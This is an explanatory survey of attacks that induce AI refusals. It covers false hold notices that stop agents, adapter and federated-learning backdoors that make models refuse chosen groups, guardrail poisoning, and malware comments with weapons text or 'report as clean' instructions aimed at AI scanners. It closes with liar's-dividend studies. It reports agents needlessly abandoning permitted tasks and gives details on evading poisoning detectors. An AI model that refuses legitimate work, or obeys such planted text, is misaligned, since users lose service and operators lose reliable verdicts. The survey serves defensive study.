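AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, give an attacker more places to leave text. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, November 2026) tested three newer models on 51 tasks, such as reviewing and publishing documents. Xiao added a false notice to material the agent would read, saying the item was on hold pending a review. The official records were unchanged, and the notice was labeled as coming from an unverified outside source.

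The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without the notice but failed with it.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions stressing caution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

The cautious instructions told the agent to stop and report if it found any warning or hold. An agent that stopped was therefore following its instructions, which were much to blame. An operator could easily miss the problem in testing, because without the false notice Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the tasks under either set of instructions.

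These results also suggest that reasoning through a request is not enough protection. In one log, DeepSeek-V4-Pro noted that the file was recorded as approved, contrary to the notice, but followed the notice anyway. Reasoning may help a model dismiss a meaningless string, but a false warning is coherent, so the model has to check whether its source has any authority.

To counter this, Xiao labelled the source of each record and told the agent to check warnings against official records or the document's contents. On 15 document-analysis tasks, completion rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging the label on the false notice made little difference, because the agents could still consult the records. The gains were smaller on publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to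 38%.

Wording still affected at least one of these models. In seven tasks with a genuine legal hold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro always stopped when the document phrased the hold as a warning, and never when it stated the same hold as plain facts. The warning also expressly forbade using the document, which may explain part of the difference. The effect disappeared in the publishing tasks.

### How much access the attacks need

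| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Short trigger, full access (Zhang, Xiong and Mao) | Change the template on the user's machine | The safeguard's parameters |
| Short trigger, queries only (Zhang, Xiong and Mao) | Change the template and query the model repeatedly | Nothing about the model's internals |
| Searched blocker (Shafran and colleagues) | Add one document, edit it thousands of times and query the system | The exact question |
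| Dangerous request in a document (Suo and colleagues) | Add documents | The questions, and the embedding model if one text is to block several |
| Document that causes vague answers (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues) | Add one document and query the system | The question |
| False warning (Xiao) | Write in a file or field that the agent reads | Roughly what the agent will read |

The attack with the highest success rate on a guardrail also needs the most access. Someone who can change files on a user's machine can often do worse than cause refusals, although Zhang, Xiong and Mao point out that a trigger is harder to notice than a crashing program. A false warning requires no search and little technical skill, and a customer who can attach a document to a complaint may already have enough access to use one.

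## Training a model to refuse a whole topic or group

The attacks in the previous section stop working once someone removes the trigger, document or notice. An attacker who can influence a model's training can instead make it refuse a harmless subject for as long as the model is in use, without adding anything detectable to the conversation.

### Who can add refusals

Developers usually teach refusal by *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on pairs of requests and responses. A few hundred harmful requests paired with refusals, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, can be enough to make a small model safe. The procedure works just as well on harmless requests, so if someone adds ordinary questions about a political party paired with refusals, the model learns to refuse those too.

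The most obvious attacker is a supplier of training data. Another is the author of an *adapter*, a small add-on module that changes a model's behaviour without altering the model itself. The usual kind, called LoRA, changes the output y of a layer to

y = W₀h + (α/r)BAh

where h is the layer's input, W₀ holds the model's original parameters, and A and B are two thin matrices that the adapter's author trains. The number r sets how thin they are, and α sets how much they count. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 32, A and B together have only 1.6% as many parameters as W₀, so an adapter is cheap to train and easy to share. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), people download and use adapters without any institutional review, and hidden behaviour is hard to find by inspecting the parameters.

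Some organisations train a model jointly through *federated learning*. Each participant trains on its own private data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. A malicious participant can therefore train on poisoned data that nobody else will see. People who ask a developer to make a model forget something may also have some influence on the model. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes research in which attackers used such requests to associate common harmless words with forgetting, which damaged the model's answers more widely.

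### Refusing one group and answering others

Earlier attacks, such as *TuBA* (2024), taught models to refuse reasonable requests when a chosen trigger appeared. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used the same kind of training for censorship and discrimination. They trained adapters that made models refuse questions about men or the Democratic Party, or questions from gamers or lawyers.

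The training examples for men and the Democratic Party came in pairs. GPT-4o wrote questions about the target and answered each with an apology, then rewrote the questions to be about other groups and answered them properly. For example, a question about men's diets might get a refusal, while the same question about women's diets gets an answer. Only the group differs, so the training doesn't push the model to refuse questions about diets in general.

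It is hard to tell how much the pairing contributed. Al Mamun and colleagues don't report a run without it, and they don't describe any pairs for gamers or lawyers, though the refusals for those groups were about as selective.

The main experiment used 10,000 training examples, of which 8,500 were ordinary instructions, 300 were real safety examples and 1,200 (12%) came from the attacker. The four models dated from 2023 and were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each went through the full set of examples 100 times. On average they refused 88% to 91% of questions on the targets and about 2% of questions on other topics.

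Al Mamun and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data and a narrower target.

| Model | Target | Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | Target questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Broad topics and groups | 12% | 90.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Broad topics and groups | 2% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad topics and groups | 2% | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B | The Democratic Party's health policy | 0.2% | 73% |
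| Llama 3.1 8B | The Democratic Party's health policy | 0.2% | 76% |

In a training set of 10,000 examples, 0.2% is only 20. A broad target requires more examples because the attacker has to supply refusals in many contexts, or the model will keep answering in contexts it hasn't seen.

These results come from small models, but size alone may not protect larger ones. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested attacks that poison the data used to teach models which answers people prefer, found that larger models were not inherently more resistant.

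### Bias in a medical chatbot and in hiring

Al Mamun and colleagues measure bias by the *demographic parity difference*, the gap between groups in how often they get a positive outcome. In a chatbot, the positive outcome is an answer, so

ΔDP = P(answer | other groups) − P(answer | target group)

This score equals the refusal rate for the target minus the rate for everyone else. For Llama 2 7B in the main experiment, it is 90.5% − 2%, or 88.5 percentage points. A model that refused everyone equally would score zero, even if it refused every request.

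The researchers tested whether the bias would carry over to a finished product by fine-tuning a poisoned adapter again on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. This produced a version of ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity. With 1% of the adapter's original data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients described as South Asian, but very few of the same questions from patients of other ethnicities.

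The researchers also built a system for screening job applications, in which a model summarises each CV and then judges the candidate from the summary. They trained the model to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. A refusal lists no qualifications, so the candidate scores badly. With 1% poisoning, the system rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates, but only 2% when the same CVs named another university. Al Mamun and colleagues report a bias of about 27 points, although by their own measure it should be 25. Rejected applicants would learn that they didn't get the job, but not that the model had refused to summarise their CVs.

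Later training weakens the attack but may not remove it. After 150 passes through 1,000 examples about cricket, a poisoned Llama 2 model still refused 19% to 27% of questions about the four targets.

### Joint training and trigger phrases

Al Mamun and colleagues tested joint training with ten participants, each holding 500 examples. One malicious participant made the shared model refuse 59% of questions on the targets, and 66% when the participant also changed its own training so that mistakes on the target counted ten times as much. But that participant supplied a tenth of the data, nearly as large a share as the attacker needed in the main experiment. In a project with a thousand participants, one would have far less influence.

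With two malicious participants, the model refused at least 95% of questions about the Democratic Party. Four defences that discount or reject suspicious updates lowered the refusal rate only to between 91% and 97%.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried to make models refuse requests of every kind. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten harmless requests paired with refusals. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of new harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

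A second version used 20 examples. Some paired an innocent-looking trigger phrase with a refusal, and the rest had no trigger and a normal answer. When the trigger was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. Al Mamun's pairs rely on the same kind of contrast, but with a group instead of a phrase. Zhang, Xiong and Mao don't report how often these models refused requests without the trigger, so it is unclear how well the attack would stay hidden. GPT-4o's lower rates may give little reassurance, since an attacker could supply far more than 20 examples.

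### Why safety checks miss the attack

Output filters miss these refusals because they look for harmful content, and a refusal contains none. Safety tests miss them too, because refusing more questions can't lower a safety score. Al Mamun's poisoned models still refused harmful requests, so they kept high safety scores. Their general helpfulness scores also stayed about the same as those of unpoisoned models.

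An operator who tracks the overall refusal rate would probably not notice the attack either. If one question in 1,000 is about the target, and the model refuses 90% of those questions instead of 2%, its overall refusal rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tried tools for detecting poisoning. PEFTGuard, which inspects an adapter's parameters, judged all ten of their poisoned adapters harmless, even though they had added similar adapters to its training data. Another detector, which looks for unusual activity inside the model, was at least 98% accurate on conventional attacks but only 5% to 13% accurate on this one. The 5% to 13% is probably the share of refused prompts it caught, because half of the test prompts were harmless and a detector that called everything normal would have been right 50% of the time. The test was also difficult because the detector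 had learned from refusals about men but was tested on refusals about the Democratic Party.

Filtering the training data did no better. Poisoned examples are often harder for a model to learn than clean ones, so the researchers discarded the hardest half of the data. This removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half the data at random would have.

### Are refusals easier to implant?

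Al Mamun and colleagues attribute these failures to how little a model has to change. A safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so the attacker only has to make it do so more often. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after training. If the model initially refuses a question with probability p, raising this to a takes a change of at least

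D(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

The same formula applies to any other behaviour, with an extra term, Δ, if the attacker also wants to change how the model carries it out.

Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time, and an attacker wants to raise that to 90%. The difficulty is 3.8. For a behaviour that appears once in a million answers, the difficulty of reaching 90% is 12.1 plus Δ. For a behaviour that already appears in 5% of answers, such as a slightly critical tone, it is only 2.4 plus Δ, so refusal is harder to implant than that tone unless Δ is more than about 1.4.

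Al Mamun and colleagues claim that refusal is easier to implant if the model already refuses at least as often as it shows the new behaviour, or if Δ is above zero. The example shows that the second condition isn't enough. The formula supports a weaker claim, that refusals are easier to implant than behaviour the model rarely shows.

Their experiment has a similar limit. They trained Llama 2 7B on the same 100 questions, either to refuse or to give answers it would not normally produce, and the refusals took smaller parameter changes. Because they compared refusals only with unlikely answers, the result doesn't show that refusals are easier to train than more ordinary changes.

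### Newer ways to find poisoned adapters

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for prompts that contain hidden triggers. When a prompt contains a trigger, some parts of a poisoned adapter respond unusually strongly to a few words. The detector monitors the 5% of the adapter's attachment points that vary least on ordinary prompts, and rejects any prompt that causes a spike there. In tests on 75 poisoned adapters, whose triggers made a model refuse, express negative sentiment or comply with harmful requests, it stopped 98.5% of prompts with triggers.

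When an attacker has implanted a refusal, though, rejecting the prompt gives them what they wanted, because the user still gets no answer. The detector helps only if the operator investigates the alarm or answers the question without the adapter. It is also unclear whether the detector would catch Al Mamun's attack, which has no secret phrase and is triggered by a subject that ordinary users raise.

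Two other methods try to repair the adapter. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) removed the part of an adapter that responds to a trigger, which cut a backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to 0%. The method requires knowing how prompts with the trigger differ from those without it, and it suppresses the backdoor without erasing it. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares how a trusted model represents refusal internally with and without the suspect adapter, then steers the adapted model back towards the original. The comparison uses sample harmful and harmless prompts, so it could miss a refusal confined to one group if no prompt mentions that group.

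A defender who suspects a particular target can ask the same questions about different groups. If the model refuses 23% of questions from one group, as ChatDoctor did, 20 questions will produce at least one refusal 99.5% of the time. It is harder to guess which of thousands of parties, companies, universities and ethnic groups to test.

### Planted harmful examples

In all the attacks described so far, the training examples paired harmless requests with refusals. An attacker with less control might plant harmful requests that mention the target and let the developer label them correctly. The attack would then rely on the model learning to refuse harmless requests about the target too. This would be like the contractor's spam, which the filter was right to block.

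Two findings suggest that this kind of attack could work. Xue and colleagues showed that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless requests with similar wording, though they weren't testing an attack on a chosen topic. Models can also learn to react to a single word. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested ways of making a small Llama model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. After one method trained the model to reply that it had no idea, it put "No" into its answers to six of ten unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger", but only two of ten when the word had a lowercase "c".

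Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested an attack closer to this on a guardrail. They targeted a method from *Rapid Response* (2024) for updating guardrails quickly, which they say Anthropic uses. When a new jailbreak gets through, a language model writes variations on it, and the guardrail trains on them, labeled unsafe. An outsider can send in jailbreaks but can't change the labels.

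The main version of the attack hides instructions inside a working jailbreak. The model that writes variations of the jailbreak follows these instructions and produces harmless questions about the attacker's target, which the system then labels unsafe. Huang and colleagues needed only 18 poisoned jailbreaks to supply about 1% of the guardrail's 6,000 training examples. The guardrail, Llama Guard 4, then blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five subjects, it blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on the target subject and less than 5% on the others. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none.

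They also made the guardrail block 98% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, but only 19% of those that mentioned its competitor Claude. To keep the attack selective, they took questions from the same collection as the guardrail's safe examples and added only the name "ChatGPT". When they used unrelated questions, the guardrail blocked 48% of the questions that mentioned Claude. This is better evidence than Al Mamun's that a close contrast makes an attack more selective.

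In these tests, however, the guardrail learned from mislabeled harmless questions. Huang and colleagues also ran the attack without hidden instructions, for example by rewriting jailbreaks to include the target's name, so most of the examples were probably real jailbreaks with the correct label. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the guardrail blocked 9.5% of harmless questions about ChatGPT, 6% of those about Claude and 8.5% of those about Google's Gemini.

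A guardrail can therefore learn from genuine attacks that mention a harmless name to treat that name as a sign of an attack, but the effect was a tenth as strong or less. Wrongly blocking one question in every 10 to 17 could still hurt a company, and a larger share of planted jailbreaks might do more damage. These results apply only to a guardrail, and none of these studies tested whether a chatbot would learn to refuse a chosen topic if an attacker planted harmful requests about it, each correctly refused, in the chatbot's own training data.

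The hidden instructions are easier to defend against. Huang and colleagues used a model trained with SecAlign to write the variations. It ignored the instructions, and the guardrail went from blocking 98% of law questions to blocking 0%. They also used another model to screen incoming jailbreaks. It missed about 10% of the poisoned ones, so an attacker would have to send about 175 to get 18 through. Neither defence is likely to stop the weaker attack, because a real jailbreak that mentions ChatGPT contains no hidden instructions and belongs among the unsafe examples.

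## Malware that carries forbidden text to stop AI scanners

An attacker can make a model refuse without poisoning it, because developers have already trained most models to turn down requests about weapons. In two cases in 2026, one of them the Ukrainian script, attackers put text about weapons into their malware, apparently to trigger such a refusal.

### The Hades packages

*Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a June 2026 report from the security firm Socket, describes 23 malicious releases on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Socket had reported 37 others a few days earlier. By the time of the June report, it had linked 471 releases to the same campaign, including those on npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript.

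Some of the 23 were doctored versions of real research software, including tools for handling patient data. Others had slightly misspelled names of popular packages. Once installed, the packages try to run a JavaScript program that searches the developer's computer for passwords, keys and access tokens. A single stolen token can let the attackers publish more malicious packages.

The JavaScript file opens with a long comment, and the malware begins straight after it. Socket describes the comment as a mixture of fake system instructions and "policy-triggering content". Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says this content is about nuclear and biological weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the comment also includes a claim that the AI reading it is running in an unrestricted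 mode without safety guidelines.

Another security firm, StepSecurity, instead reported that the comment contained instructions for the model to ignore the code below it and report the package as clean, in a finding quoted by Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*. The comment may have contained both the forbidden text and these instructions, or its wording may have varied between releases.

These two aims conflict, because a model that refuses won't report that the package is clean. An attacker who doesn't know how a scanner works might still try both, since either a refusal or a clean verdict could get the package past a badly designed system. But if the system sends refusals to a human analyst, the weapons text could lead to the discovery of malware that the model would otherwise have reported as clean.

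It is unclear who was responsible. Zscaler links earlier waves of the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, but somebody released the worm's complete source code on 12 May 2026, so anyone could have used it after that.

### GuardBreaker

ESET calls the trick in the Ukrainian script GuardBreaker. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported the case on 31 August 2026. The script belonged to UAC-0099, an espionage group that has targeted government bodies, financial institutions and media in Ukraine since at least 2022. ESET's *MATCHBOIL* concludes from these targets, with medium confidence, that the group is aligned with Russian interests.

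The group usually emails its victims a link to an archive file that contains a script. The group has to trick the victim into opening the script, which then installs MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware.

In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 also tried to avoid inspection in a more traditional way, by checking whether the victim's computer was running analysis tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. But the group may have added it without any specific information about the target, because adding a comment takes almost no effort.

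Such comments also spread easily. Fetterman found the earlier comment about prime numbers, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. All nine appeared within 15 months of the original.

### How a refusal becomes a false negative

A refusal lets malware through only if the scanner fails open. The attack depends on the following steps.

| Step | Part responsible |
|---|---|
| The scanner takes text from the file, including comments, and gives it to the model | Surrounding system |
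| The scanner doesn't clearly separate the file's text from its own instructions | Surrounding system |
| The model, or a guardrail in front of it, refuses because of the planted text | Model or guardrail |
| The software receives an answer that contains no verdict | Surrounding system |
| The software treats the missing verdict as clearance and lets the file through | Surrounding system |

At the third step, the model mistakes the planted text for part of the user's request, as Qwen3.5-4B did with single words. Separating the two more clearly should help, but it may not if the refusal comes from a guardrail that checks the whole input for forbidden subjects. The operator may also be unable to change that guardrail, because the model's supplier often controls it.

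The last step turns a needless refusal into a false negative. Suppose the model misses a share m of malicious files when it gives a verdict. The planted text makes it refuse with probability r, and the system lets through a share q of the files it refuses. If the model is equally likely to refuse files it would have caught and files it would have missed, the chance that a malicious file gets through is

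P(pass) = rq + (1 − r)m

The planted text helps the attacker only if the system lets through a larger share of refused files (q) than the model would have missed without the text (m). If the model refuses a share r of the files that carry the text, the text changes the chance that a malicious file gets through by r(q − m).

Suppose a model misses 10% of the malicious files it scans, and the planted text makes it refuse to scan 40% of them. If the system clears every file the model refuses to scan, 46% of the malicious files get through. If it blocks those files instead, only 6% get through, and the attacker would do better to leave the text out.

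A system that sends refused files to a person falls in between. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco (2026) points out that human review can give the attacker time to finish the attack. If a malicious package stays available for download while it waits for review, it has in effect passed the scan.

Attackers can also keep an AI scanner from reaching a verdict without making it refuse. ESET describes an npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A system that handled refusals correctly would still let that package through if it treated an unfinished scan as a pass.

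### Why conventional scanners are unaffected

Conventional scanners don't interpret a comment's meaning, so forbidden text doesn't trigger a refusal. Some search for signatures of earlier malware, and others measure how random the code looks, because scrambled code tends to look more random. A program that analyses the code's structure can discard comments, as the computer does when it runs the file. Other tools run the file and monitor what it does. Socket therefore writes that the planted text is "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines a file without running it.

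In the example above, suppose a conventional scanner also checks every file and independently misses 20% of the malicious ones. Even if the model refused every time and the system ignored every refusal, only 20% of the malicious files would get through.

The Hades attackers used other methods against conventional scanners. In some packages, they hid the code that starts the malware inside a compiled component, where a scanner that reads only Python source would not see it. Another package lacked the malicious JavaScript file but contained a program that searched the computer for it. This could evade a scanner that looks for the two together, although the omission may have been a mistake.

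The comment can even make malware easier to catch. Fetterman notes that text meant to influence a model has to be in plain language, so a defender can always detect it. Requests for help with nuclear weapons, for example, stand out because few ordinary scripts contain them.

Blocking every file with such text would also block some harmless ones, such as collections of dangerous requests that developers use to test whether models refuse them. If a scanner blocks every file that its model refuses to examine, an attacker could get a harmless package blocked by adding a comment with such text to it, which would be an overblocking attack that involves no malware.

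### Evidence from the two cases

Neither Socket nor ESET reports that the planted text made any scanner refuse. Socket says only that such text can cause refusals or confusion "in weak pipelines". Its own AI scanner flagged one package from the campaign, but that package lacked the JavaScript file with the planted comment, so this doesn't show how the scanner would have handled the text.

The lack of reported successes is only weak evidence that the trick fails, because security firms can describe only the malware they find. A file that got past every scanner might not appear in any report.

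In a study of 84 malware samples, Fetterman reports a 35% success rate. This can't be read as a refusal rate, because the study also includes instructions to return a clean verdict.

### Tests on Claude Opus 4.6

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested a similar trick on a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March and April 2026, before either case became public. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* covers ways to make a website's JavaScript harder for the model to understand. The main test program was harmless and used simulated physical forces to arrange a diagram.

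In seven exploratory tests, Guzmán Lorenzo added text that did not affect how the program ran, including misleading comments, legal threats and material about weapons of mass destruction. The text never changed the model's analysis. The model identified it as dead code (code that never runs) or as prompt injection.

Seven tests can't rule out a substantial refusal rate. If such text caused refusals 30% of the time, seven tests would produce none about 8% of the time. The evidence about weapons text is even weaker, because the study's list of experiments includes only two files that contained it, one of them mixed with other material. At a 30% refusal rate, two tests would produce no refusals about half the time.

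Opus 4.6 did refuse to help when readable code behaved like malware, such as functions that assembled stolen credentials or ransom notes. It refused in all three repeated runs, as did Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Criminal-sounding names alone were not enough to cause a refusal. When a function had a name about stealing credentials but only calculated a distance, Opus 4.6 recognised it as physics.

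An attacker could try to cause refusals with code that looks malicious, but those refusals might be less useful to them. In one exploratory run with realistic malware, Opus 4.6 classified the whole file as malware and refused to read further. A scanner that can parse that answer has detected the malware. The study counted refusals by keywords, including "malware", so its counts don't separate answers like this from refusals that give no diagnosis.

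Hiding the malware-like functions may change the result. When Guzmán Lorenzo obfuscated the code to conceal what it did, Opus 4.6 analysed it fully instead of refusing, but this happened in a single run. The model refused a second obfuscated file, which combined the same functions with misleading variable names, in all five repeated runs.

Refusals also depended on how the request was worded. Opus 4.6 refused a file with misleading names but no malware in all five runs when the request mentioned security, but never when it was asked only to make the code readable. A malware scanner's instructions are likely to mention security, so a scanner might refuse more readily than the model did in the seven tests. Guzmán Lorenzo did not report a test that combined a security-related request with weapons text.

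Bianco gives another reason to think security work may provoke refusals even when no attacker is trying to cause them. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security tasks and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses.

One person designed, ran and scored Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, and the seven tests of harmless text used a different interface from the repeated runs. The study is reasonable evidence that planted text doesn't reliably stop Opus 4.6, but it can't show how often such text might work.

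### Tests on older models

In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) also wanted to protect code from AI analysis. They got many more refusals, mostly from small, older models. In a preliminary test, they took ten harmless Python programs and added a block of insecure code that would never run. A comment called the block dangerous and told the model not to analyse it. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, two code models with about 7 billion parameters each, then examined every program three times. Each refused in fewer than half of its 30 answers.

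Some of those refusals may have had little to do with safety training. The comment directly ordered the model not to analyse the code, and a model that obeyed would also count as refusing.

In the main test, Rao and colleagues altered programs in eight ways, including adding warning comments, alarming variable names and insecure code that never runs. A search program tried combinations of these changes on 100 harmless programs and kept the combinations that best prevented analysis.

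| Model | Refusals with random combinations | Refusals with combinations found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 26% | 70% |
| CodeLlama | 21% | 84% |
| CodeGemma | 0% | 0% |

Every program the search produced contained warning comments. The refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because the software that classified the answers could also count a model's statement that the task was too difficult as a refusal.

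The altered programs worked less well on most larger models, which the search had not used. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for 93 of the 100 programs and Llama 3.3 for 83, so they refused at most 7 and 17 respectively. Rao and colleagues found that larger models often detected the planted material and removed it. GPT-4o was an exception, refusing about 40% of the time.

They suggest that GPT-4o refused so often, and CodeGemma never did, because GPT-4o had stronger safety training. This would support the idea that safety training opens a new route for attackers. However, they didn't measure the strength of either model's safety training independently of these refusals, and the models differ in many other ways.

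Neither Rao and colleagues nor Guzmán Lorenzo tested a complete malware scanner. Their results give some idea of r, the chance that a model refuses, which ranged from 0% to 84% in the main Acoda test. The results can't show how many refused files a real scanner would let through. If it let none of them through, even an 84% refusal rate would not help the attacker.

### Cover stories

Against newer models, a believable explanation may work better than forbidden text. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that gives malware an innocent cover story, written in text that never runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the malware as harmless in 85.7% of cases. GPT-5.5 Pro downgraded its verdicts to "suspicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 often rated the malware as less severe. These models routinely rejected direct instructions planted in a file but were more vulnerable to a story that fitted the other evidence,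 much as Xiao's agents were misled by plausible warnings about documents.

Telling the model to be suspicious of comments that justify the code reduced the problem, but the model still judged 42.9% of the malicious samples harmless. A cover story may suit a malware author better than weapons text, because a file wrongly judged harmless can get past a system that blocks everything its model refuses to examine. Like the comment about prime numbers, though, a cover story is not an overblocking attack.

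## The liar's dividend and what warnings do to belief in true reports

People, like machines, can become too suspicious, and this may benefit someone incriminated by a genuine recording. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, an article about realistic AI-generated video and audio. They argued that once people know convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake.

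Falsely claiming that a real recording is fake can help the defence even if the judges eventually reject the claim, presumably because the prosecution must spend time proving that the recording is real. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) gives the example of a commander who sees a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned the audio.

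### Denials, planted fakes and warnings

Discussions of the liar's dividend often fail to distinguish three acts. One is calling a genuine item fake. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister answered photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Another is planting fakes to cast doubt on genuine items that resemble them, as the contractor did with the spam filter. The third is warning people about fakes in good faith, as journalists, teachers and social media companies do.

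A false denial is usually about one item, and the liar doesn't have to make any fakes. A warning given in good faith may also lower people's belief in genuine items, though it is not an attack. Researchers have run many experiments on denials and warnings, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence about planted fakes.

### Do false denials work?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they surveyed a total of 15,287 American adults in five online surveys. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants then read a reply the researchers had written for the politician, while a comparison group usually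 saw no reply.

The researchers wrote two kinds of false denial. One emphasised how hard it is to know what is true amid so much misinformation. The other blamed the politician's opponents, to rally supporters. In the first and fourth experiments, some participants watched a video of the politician's remarks, and others read a transcript. The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

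| Experiment and type of denial | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| February 2021, blaming opponents | 0.15 | No clear effect |
| November 2022, uncertainty | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| November 2022, blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a false denial, the figure was 32% to 34%. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, the figures were 58% without a reply and about 49% with a false denial.

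Across the text experiments, denials that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. The researchers had thought voters from the other party might punish a politician for such a claim, but found no sign of this.

It is less clear that the denials made people disbelieve the story. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief, possibly because the question was vague. The fifth experiment asked whether the politician had said the words in the report. Of those who saw no reply, 44% thought so, compared with 36% of those who read one denial and 35% of those who read the other. Some participants may also have liked a politician who fought back, whether or not they believed the denial.

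It is also unclear how much the denials' success depended on the existence of fakes. Chesney and Citron's idea is that fakes make lying more useful to a guilty person than it was before deepfakes. In the third experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did and by 0.06 more than the plain denial did, but the second difference could easily have been due to chance. The experiment could not test whether plain denials have themselves become more believable because people know about fakes.

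Fact-checks may cancel the benefit. In the second experiment, some participants read a false denial followed by a statement that the denial was wrong, and they supported the politician about as much as participants who saw no reply. However, the denial alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison, so the fact-check had little to remove.

The real benefit could be smaller than in these surveys, because participants read the denial immediately after the scandal, when it had the best chance of countering a bad first impression. It could also be larger, because the politicians were no longer in office, and a current leader could repeat the denial many times with help from friendly media.

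### Does the distrust spread?

In the four experiments that compared a false denial with silence, the denial did not significantly change people's trust in the media. This is evidence against category-level distrust, because people who had learned from one denial to reject news reports in general should have reported less trust in the media. Any doubt seems to have been mostly limited to the story the politician denied.

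The evidence is limited, though. Only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media, so trust may not have had much room to fall. The question was also about the media as a whole, so someone could become more suspicious of reports about politicians' offensive remarks without changing their answer. A better test would be to show participants other genuine reports of the same kind and ask whether they believed them.

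Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust, because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporting was right.

Participants in these experiments read a politician's claim that a story was false, but they saw no planted fakes resembling the story. Seeing such fakes would give people much stronger evidence that fakes are common than a denial does, since the politician has an obvious reason to lie. Planted fakes might therefore spread more distrust than the denials did.

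### Denying a video

The idea of the liar's dividend came from concern about deepfakes, but Schiff and colleagues found that denials worked better against text than against video. People may find video harder to dismiss. The wording of the denials may also have mattered. Politicians in the video groups said that the recording was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, while those in the text groups only had to say that the story was false.

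The one success against video came in November 2022, just after elections that may have made people more partisan. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown, with the share of participants who had never heard of them falling from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the repeat. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* summarises this work for a general audience and suggests that false claims about video may become more effective as awareness grows. But the two experiments recruited people through different companies, so the change could have had other causes.

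A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a large effect for video. The researchers analysed answers from 182 people surveyed in Germany in early 2024. Each participant watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and was asked to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Each then read either an apology from the politician or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

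Participants who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.39 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.97 among those who read the apology. For the other politician, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The deepfake claim also made people more likely to think the video was fake.

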